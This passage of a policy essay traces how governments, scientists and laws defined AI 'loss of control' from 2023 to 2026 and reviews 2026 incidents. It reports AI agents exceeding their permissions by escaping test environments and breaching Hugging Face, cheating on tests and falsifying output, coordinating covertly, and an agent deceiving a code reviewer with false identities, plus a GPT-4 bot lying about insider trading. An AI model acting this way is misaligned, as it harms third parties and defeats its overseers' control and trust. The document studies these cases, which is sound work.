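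Not all scientists were asking for milder words. The four British national academies used the phrase "existential risk" in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, and asked for action on both immediate and longer-term concerns. Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, told delegates to be "more scientific, more rigorous with the language", according to Data Center Knowledge. He was complaining about the term "frontier model", and the Declaration uses "frontier AI" repeatedly.

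Caution may still explain part of the change. If officials wanted to cover people gradually handing over decisions as well as machines that seek power, the broader phrase improved on a draft that was too narrow.

### Political convenience

A vague description of a risk creates little pressure to act on it. If 28 governments had declared that machines might take control and wipe out humanity, voters would have asked why none of them was proposing a law. Fortune (2023) mentioned a "flurry of lobbying" before the summit and described it as unsurprising that the Declaration mostly recorded what countries already thought.

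But Sunak's conduct is evidence against this explanation of the wording. In one public speech, he talked about extinction and refused to "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't understand. Strong language did not force him to regulate. It probably helped him, since it gave him a reason to hold the summit and set up the institute. A prime minister with his interests would have preferred the Declaration to keep the wording that described AI itself as acting.

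Convenience better explains why the Declaration left out stronger remedies. Governments could accept that the harm might be catastrophic as long as they did not have to accept the measures it might require. Teo's delegates discussed a pause, and other participants discussed legal requirements and proof of safety, but the Declaration includes none of these. Its signatories promised research and cooperation and recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. The Chair's statement lists the more ambitious policies as topics for future summits.

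### Agreement among many states

The simplest explanation is that dozens of delegations had to accept every sentence. The timing supports this, because the wording in which the machine itself acts disappeared while other governments had the draft, but stayed in the paper that Britain published alone. Other documents from the same week fit the pattern. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and its definition of the most powerful models includes ones that could evade human control or oversight through deception. The same day, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct that lists actions for every stage of an AI system's life (Taylor Wessing, 2023). In it, they asked developers to watch for models that copy themselves or train other models.

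One government's order mentioned deception and seven governments' code mentioned self-copying, while the declaration by 28 governments referred to "issues". The comparison isn't perfect, because the order and the code have to be specific enough for developers to know what to look for, while a declaration of shared concern can be vague.

There is little evidence that China disliked the phrase "loss of control". Its own Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Britain did have good reason to drop any wording that Beijing disliked, because it badly wanted China's signature. Sunak boasted afterwards that people who said China would never agree had been wrong.

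Chinese scientists had also accepted stronger language. Earlier in October, researchers from China and the West had met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In their statement, published on 31 October in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they warned that future AI systems "may escape human control altogether" and that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. They wanted governments to set red lines and to be able to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They also warned that even aligned systems could "disempower existing institutions". British officials had left out this possibility when they wrote about people handing control to misaligned systems.

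The signatories included Russell and Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who then chaired the Bletchley roundtable on leaps in capability, also signed. Russell went further than the statement, saying that if developers could not show that their systems were safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao, Zhang and a third Tsinghua professor also put their names to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) that month.

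Scientists don't speak for the Chinese government, and they had no treaty partners to satisfy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that China's leaders later praised Bletchley repeatedly and became increasingly wary of catastrophic risk, but that only shows their views after the summit. Still, all this evidence does rule out the idea that the subject was taboo in China.

Other delegations also had reasons to want changes. Developing countries got a passage on the digital divide and on help with building their own AI capacity. The European Commission, according to Milligan and Deutsch, wanted the text to fit its own legislation, though it also wanted loss of control covered. Their article appeared before the final wording was settled, so it can't show who asked to remove the mention of the machine. The need for broad agreement best explains the change, and the evidence doesn't support blaming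 China in particular.

British officials brought back some of the dropped wording once they were again speaking only for themselves. Within about a week, Clifford was describing loss of control as a risk that advanced systems "act in ways that are not aligned with our values and intentions", which again mentioned values and described the systems as acting. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, used wording close to the leaked draft. The House of Lords Library quotes him on "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

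## How later reports and laws defined loss of control

From November 2023 onwards, officials, scientists and legislators wrote definitions of loss of control that people could try to apply. Governments could sign a declaration about "issues of control" without agreeing what the words meant, but a laboratory that tests models has to know what to look for, and a company that must report a loss of control has to know whether one has happened. The definitions differ on whether the AI system has to act against its operators, whether the loss has to be permanent, and how much harm it has to do.

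An invented case helps show the differences. A software company assigns an AI agent to delete old files in a closed test environment. The agent finds a password in one of the files, uses it to reach the company's live servers, and deletes some customer records. An engineer notices after an hour and switches the agent off. Staff restore the records from a backup, and the episode costs the company about $20,000. The agent hurts nobody, doesn't lie and doesn't resist the shutdown, so the case is milder than some real incidents of 2026.

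### Abilities that testers could look for

The first working definition came within days of the summit, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Officials worried that the people supervising a more capable and autonomous AI system might be "no longer capable of effectively constraining the system's behaviour". This wording doesn't require the system to resist anyone, or the loss to be permanent or harmful. The document also mentioned experts' fear that humanity could lose control with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also used this larger meaning, calling humanity's complete loss of control "the most unlikely but extreme risk".

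The narrower meaning suited an organisation whose job was to test models one at a time. Its evaluators would look for the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously and adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones and so speed up progress. This is a cautious version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which officials had left out of their chapter on loss of control a few weeks earlier. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan quoted Good on why it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

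In the invented case, the engineer constrained the agent, though an hour late, so by this definition the company probably kept control. The institute's evaluators would still have wanted to know about the incident, because the agent got past a barrier its operators relied on.

At the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and self-copying without explicit permission. The statement didn't use the phrase "loss of control", but it again described AI systems as acting themselves, an idea that negotiators had removed from the Bletchley Declaration.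 The British discussion paper had treated an active loss of control as requiring both a disposition and the capabilities to succeed, while the Seoul statement recognised that either one could be a severe risk.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the 27 countries. Its absence may have made firmer wording easier to agree on. The interim version of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley may also have helped, and the ministers noted it in their statement.

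According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The invented agent showed the kind of ability that worried them, but they had not decided how much evasion was too much, so nobody could tell from their statement whether the agent had crossed the limit.

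### Whether anyone can regain control

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written by scientists working under Yoshua Bengio, distinguished the permanence of a loss of control from its severity. It stated that even an irreversible loss of control of some systems was "not necessarily catastrophic". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares this to computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, and almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

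That edition defined loss of control as scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The invented case clearly doesn't meet this definition, because the engineer had a way to regain control and used it. The definition covers both passive and active loss of control, though the scientists noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study.

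In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the test to whether regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI system has spread through a country's electricity network, and engineers know that they can remove it by shutting the network down for a month. Under a strict reading of the 2025 wording, they haven't lost control because they have a clear path to regaining it, but under the 2026 wording they have, because that path is extremely costly. The newer test is easier to apply during a crisis, when people can estimate what a remedy would cost but can't know whether a loss will be permanent. It still lacks a figure for "extremely costly".

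*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition on the ground that it covers only catastrophic or existential risks, but the definition is broader than that. Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity and that they chose to concentrate on the worst. For example, a program that copied itself onto every computer in the world might be extremely costly to remove yet do very little damage.

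Both editions list loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside reliability problems such as the ordinary failures of AI agents. Hospital software that misses tumours therefore fits under "malfunctions", though it fitted neither of the two Bletchley headings. The invented agent belongs there too. The second edition moves part of its discussion of the gradual handover of decisions to a section on human autonomy, and its chapter on loss of control concentrates on systems that actively undermine human control.

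In the discussion paper, an active loss of control required a system to have the capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully. A third requirement was later added, a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. For example, a customer service chatbot has far fewer chances to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computing. In the invented case, the forgotten password provided the opportunity.

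### Rules for developers in Europe

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) made loss of control a risk that companies have to manage. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who sign the code use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These match Bletchley's two categories, loss of control and misuse, with misuse divided into its main forms.

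The code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. On a literal reading, the software company's case counts, because the company could not reliably direct its agent for an hour, even though it could shut the agent down.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), written for the AI safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues objected to reading the code so literally. They pointed out that incidents fitting the literal reading already happen. One coding system wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on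 the EU market and be able to spread widely, and an accident costing $20,000 meets neither condition.

They are right about the accident, but the code defines a risk, and small accidents are evidence about risks. A developer who heard about the invented case would have good reason to ask what the same model might do with access to a bank. The case may well also fit what the code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

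The code does not require a loss of control to be permanent. It lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, not among the essential ones. It also does not require a model to act against anyone, although it lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to a change of goals among the causes.

### California's reporting rule

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, is stricter about harm but vaguer about control. The law has two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). For planning, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. This includes incidents in which a model evades "the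 control of its frontier developer or user". The law therefore specifies whose control is at stake, which the Bletchley Declaration had left open.

The threshold for reporting is much lower. Developers must tell the state within 15 days about any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. One injured person is enough, and the loss of control can be temporary. Legislators did not define "loss of control" itself, so developers will probably look first for an injury when deciding whether to report.

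This leads to some odd results. The invented case is not reportable. It probably would be if the deleted records had belonged to a hospital and a patient had received the wrong drug as a result, even though the engineer regained control within the hour. If the agent had instead caused $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the loss-of-control rule would not apply, and neither would the catastrophic-harm rule, which starts above $1 billion.

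A separate rule applies even when no harm occurs. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An agent that falsified its logs to hide that it had spent an hour on the wrong servers might qualify, but only if it deceived the company that built it and not just a customer.

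Every year, starting by January 2027, state officials must review how the law defines the models and developers it applies to. The review doesn't cover the meaning of loss of control.

### China's framework

Chinese regulators published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first version. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, attribute it to the country's most influential AI standards body. They found growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Britain chose a similar pair of risks for the Bletchley summit.

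The regulator's statement, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, sets the goal of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". This is good evidence that loss of control has become an official concern in China. It doesn't show how a Chinese regulator would classify an agent that strays for an hour, since "controllable" here describes a whole industry. An international group of experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 defined loss of control in almost the same words as Bengio's first report, but added that the systems must pose "catastrophic and existential risks".

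### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues thought that vague definitions could lead people to raise false alarms over small failures and miss early signs of large ones. They found little help in other industries' definitions. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, which a pilot may correct in seconds. In the nuclear industry, it can mean either a mislaid radioactive source or an explosion like the one at Chernobyl.

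They then reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- deviation, which causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great harm and is difficult, but possible, to contain;
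- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 American assessment of when a cyber attack on data becomes a national event. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict. Because none was a deviation, they concluded that deviations, including the invented case, should not count as loss of control.

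The distinction is useful, but little evidence supports the threshold. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so the scenarios don't show where between those two figures an accident becomes a loss of control. People who write warnings also tend to choose dramatic examples, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would classify a small one.

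Another weakness of the method is that the researchers meant to measure both how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to stop, but used the same dollar estimate for both, so the two scales can't vary independently. A single dollar figure is a poor description of the 2010 flash crash, which was enormous but lasted only minutes, or of a harmless virus that may never go away. The researchers accepted that economic damage might not be the perfect measure and invited others to find a better one.

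Their work seems to have influenced the 2026 international report. They had noted that the 2025 wording left it unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording, published three months later, settled this. The report's account of deployment environments also resembles their advice to limit an agent's access and permissions to what its task requires. Some influence is likely because Stix was one of the report's writers, though there were about 30 of them.

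| Text | Must the system act against its operators? | Must the loss be permanent? | How severe must it be? | Does the one-hour case count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | No | No | Not stated | Probably not |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Yes, or without their permission | No | "Severe" | Only as a warning sign |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | No clear way back | Any level | No |
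| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly | Permanent, or extremely costly to reverse | Any level, with a focus on the worst | No |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025 | No | No | A significant impact on the EU market | Literally yes, but not as a systemic risk |
| SB 53's rule on loss of control, 2025 | No | No | One death or injury | No |
| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | No | No, but hard to contain | About $1.4 billion | No, it is a deviation |

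Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes one from the Institute for Security and Technology, with warning levels from 0 to 5. It also quotes a policy specialist who called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The institute's definition includes the ability to return a system to an earlier safe state, as the staff in the invented case did when they switched off the agent and restored the backup.

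These texts almost entirely leave out gradual loss of control. SB 53 requires a single incident, and the slow handover in Critch's production web doesn't include one. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because its outcome was too uncertain for them to estimate its cost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what they depend on. It also criticizes earlier definitions for not explaining what being in control means. The criticism is fair, but a legislator who wants companies to file reports within 15 days needs an event with a date, which a gradual loss doesn't have.

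### What the institute's new name changed

On 13 February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute would no longer watch for societal risks and no longer seemed to be concentrating on "AI running amok". A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, replied that it had focused on security from the start.

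The government said explicitly that the institute would not focus on bias. This reversed a promise ministers had made just before Bletchley. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed.

The claim about runaway AI has not held up. Bengio and colleagues reproduced results that the institute published in 2025, under its new name, on tasks a model would need to complete to replicate on its own. Two leading models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. The institute's staff also provided the secretariat for the 2026 report, which has a long section on loss of control. In October 2025 the head of MI5 named the institute alongside his own service and GCHQ as bodies that should be thinking hard about autonomous AI. According to the House of Lords Library, he added that AI "may never 'mean' us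 harm" but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless.

Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argued that the institute now dealt only with security, which she defined as protecting AI from outside threats and malicious people. Under that definition, the institute would have had no reason to test for self-replication. A broader idea of security existed by then. The European code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies, because a model might copy itself out of its developer's computers. Loss of control survived the institute's change of name because officials could treat it as a security problem more easily than they could a biased hiring program.

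### Paris and Delhi

Two days before the renaming, the summit in Paris ended with a declaration that Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government cited concerns about global governance and national security. Meyer says the declaration refers to inclusive AI, digital divides and international frameworks. Neither he nor Rachovitsa lists loss of control among its subjects. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

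The thresholds that ministers had hoped to prepare for Paris were still missing a year later. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it remained difficult to assess when a model was likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. Their report included the definition of loss of control, and its sponsors planned to present it at the next summit, in Delhi. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw welcomed tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but he stressed inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, and didn't mention loss of control.

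### Westminster and Washington in 2026

In Britain, pressure to return to the older, broader meaning came from legislators. By July 2026, more than 125 of them supported a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The pressure group ControlAI runs the campaign, and Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads it.

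Its supporters use the word "superintelligence", which Sunak used at the Royal Society and negotiators kept out of the Declaration. Most definitions written since then omit it, because a system can escape control without being superintelligent. Recognising superintelligence as a threat would give the subject political weight, but it would not help a regulator decide what to do about the agent on the wrong servers, or about a much more dangerous one that was still well short of superintelligence. Berger also wanted heavy investment in British AI to make the country less dependent on American and Chinese models. That is a separate aim, and it could add to the competition that worried Critch.

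Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings. Berger welcomed this but still described formal recognition as a goal. Narayan said that nations had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it", which could refer to losing control of machines but more naturally refers to falling behind other countries. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) described a government concerned mainly with growth, electricity and access to foreign models. The government had inherited an institute with a strong reputation, the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute gives Britain a way to test for loss of control, but not a policy on how to respond if a test finds signs of it.

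US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed the widest definition in their 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would cover any system that breaks its operators' rules, pursues goals they didn't intend or "operates beyond the scope intended" by them. The invented agent and the video recommender that learns to make its users angry both meet this definition in several ways. Such a broad definition makes some sense in a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely these incidents are, since small failures are the ones it could count, but it would make much less sense as a trigger for an emergency shutdown.

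In July 2026, members of both parties introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Participants at Bletchley had left a similar idea, an "infallible off-switch", for later meetings. Any law that requires a shutdown must specify who can order it and how serious the situation must be first. Existing definitions of loss of control range in severity from a system breaking a rule to the end of humanity.

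## The evidence, from the 2023 demonstrations to the 2026 agent incidents

Delegates at Bletchley had little experimental evidence about whether an AI system could escape control. Some of the most relevant evidence came from ARC Evals, then the testing arm of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and later a separate organisation called METR. In August 2023 its researchers reported testing AI agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles.

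In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools. They gave each agent one attempt at each of 12 tasks that might matter to a system trying to survive without its developer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

This was reassuring about the models of 2023, but the researchers warned that it did not rule out much more capable agents in the near future. They expected that further training of the same models could be enough to produce better agents. Because the researchers had assigned the tasks, the test also measured only ability, and not whether an agent would try to copy itself without being asked.

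A demonstration at the summit was more relevant to disposition. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reported that members of the Frontier AI Taskforce presented work by Apollo Research. A GPT-4 bot managed investments for an invented firm. It received a made-up inside tip, bought shares based on it without telling the firm, and denied using inside information when asked. Fortune (2023) reported that the bot had judged the risk worth taking to help the company.

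No real money was involved, and the researchers had designed the situation to be tempting. A recorded conversation can show that a model is capable of such a lie, but not how often it would tell one. The bot also had no way to stop anyone from switching it off.

Both results fitted the view of the delegates at Josephine Teo's roundtable, who considered current systems "relatively easily controlled". The UK government recorded three reasons for this view: the systems needed prompting, failed at long plans, and could do little in the real world. The delegates expected future models to improve in all three respects, and by the summer of 2026 the best models had. People still gave them tasks, but the models could work for days without anyone directing the steps, and they could reach real companies' computers.

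### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off some usual safeguards and was running the models as agents in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped this environment and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for millions of developers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

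The trouble had begun during training two months earlier. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the 64 days from when OpenAI staff first noticed something wrong to the end of the shutdown. OpenAI's own timeline starts two weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, though OpenAI meant them to work separately |
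| 26 May | An agent gains unauthorised internet access, and an internal team notices activity of this kind |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that stopping the test is unnecessary |
| 5–8 July | The security team makes repairs, the tests resume, and agents regain internet access |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
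| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the breach and says so publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, stops training, and finds one last version still running |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the early entries, which OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know about the messages between agents.

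The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Hugging Face's own staff, helped by AI models, detected and stopped the activity on its systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they had already gone to the police when they learned whose models were involved. Booth judged the immediate consequences limited but thought the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse ones.

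METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

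Most of the agents did not need to steal the answers, because within about four hours they had found a general way to cheat. Having read a paper about the test, they treated it as likely that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheats, so they spent days trying to make their results look legitimate. More than 96 transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, though these were trial runs that a reader could easily spot. OpenAI's scorer did not in fact check for obvious cheats, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

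Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made matters worse. They made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had rewarded them.

OpenAI later measured how much its missing safeguards mattered. With the instructions and software that surround its public models, the tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had already used the incident to improve its monitors.

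OpenAI paused part of its training to strengthen its security, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or remedies, so the public must rely mostly on the company's account of how well these worked.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

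Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions. It misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how the two models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, that agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the reviewer who had to approve it. When someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier posts to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code. AISI's investigators found no resulting harm, but they said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

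AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so no agent had broken out of a closed environment. AISI had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

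AISI also admitted that it had set up some runs badly, so that the task looked impossible by legitimate means. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell when the agent treated its surroundings as real and when it treated them as a fictional test. The difference affects how much the deception reveals about the model, but the code would have had the same effect on anyone who ran it in either case.

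### A longer list of cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one of the year's better-known cases, which came to light in early September, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, in part under a name resembling its administrator's. Techdirt reported in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that the company had apparently known for months. Ruiz wrote in a newsletter article on 28 September, *Did OpenAI lose control?*, that OpenAI paused training a second time after agents left a closed environment and probed government websites.

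The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But the number of published cases is a poor measure of how common such incidents are, because it depends on how hard each company looks and how much it admits. A company that reports nothing may have safer models or worse monitoring. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do.

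Earlier episodes had been easier to dismiss. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, contrasts the July breach with two cases involving Anthropic's models. In one, spies used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign, but people directed the campaign, so it counts as misuse. In the other, a model left a closed environment because a simulated user had told it to, and it attacked nobody outside. In the July breach, people had asked for hacking, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as the target.

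### How the UN's scientists classed the incident

In August 2025, the United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with Yoshua Bengio as one of its chairs. The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published on 21 September 2026 and was about the Hugging Face incident. It presents the incident as an unusually clear warning, from outside the laboratory, of "one possible route" to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that their makers did not intend.

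This classification is more cautious than some headlines. Booth reported that observers considered the incident the first real case of loss of control, whereas the panel treated it as an early warning of something more severe. The panel did not estimate how likely that was or when it might happen. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The British discussion paper and later reports had set out these requirements for an active loss of control.

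The panel defined loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The European code uses similar wording. OpenAI did stop its agents, but for weeks it failed to constrain them, and its repairs in early July lasted only a few days. Under that definition, there is a good case that OpenAI temporarily lost control. But on Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident would be only a deviation unless it turned out to have caused enormous damage.

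The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would deal with the first problem but might not stop future agents that understood it and planned around it.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

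Some critics reject the graver lesson because they think words such as "rogue" misdescribe software that pursued its assigned task under weak safeguards. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result.

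By then, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues worried that investigators who started by asking why the model misbehaved might treat the breach as a new phenomenon that nobody could have foreseen, which would help the company's legal defence. They wanted investigators to start with the people who loosened the rules, ignored the alert of 27 June and resumed the tests in July. They also pointed out that OpenAI had fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

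The critics are right about responsibility, and the timeline strongly supports their case. But a company can be to blame for losing control of something. If a haulage firm skips its brake checks and a lorry runs away downhill, the driver has lost control and the firm is liable for the damage.

The claim that the software did what its makers built it to do is also an odd objection to the theory of loss of control, because it is very close to Stuart Russell's version of it. In his example, a coffee-fetching robot causes trouble without malice or malfunction. Tucker and colleagues themselves quote the panel's note that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from corporate choices about training and access.

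They replied that the panel did not keep to this, for example when it compared the agents' written reasoning to a pattern in human psychology. They consider such reasoning only a plausible continuation of the preceding text, not a guide to intentions. That is a good reason to be careful about claims about motives, but it has less force against findings about actions, since the falsified output and the data taken from Hugging Face exist whatever the agents' reasoning meant.

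Weak safeguards also can't be the whole explanation, because some agents that came across the shared messages declined to take part even though they were working under the same weak rules. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Nguyen and colleagues wrote that no evidence suggested the agents could not be controlled. That fairly describes what OpenAI could have done in May, but it is harder to reconcile with early July, when the security team did intervene and the agents were back on the internet within days.

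### Which steps of the old arguments people have now seen

The incidents bear out some parts of the Oxford and Berkeley arguments and leave others untested.

| Step in the argument | What the 2026 incidents add |
|---|---|
| An agent uses unauthorised means to reach its goal | Observed in both incidents |
| It gathers resources that would help with many goals | Observed, in tests of hacking |
| It hides what it is doing | Observed, mostly from an automatic scorer but also from people |
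| It protects its own existence and its present goal | Not observed, with some evidence the other way |
| It behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending | Not observed |
| It escapes for good | Not observed |
| It gains a decisive strategic advantage | Not observed |

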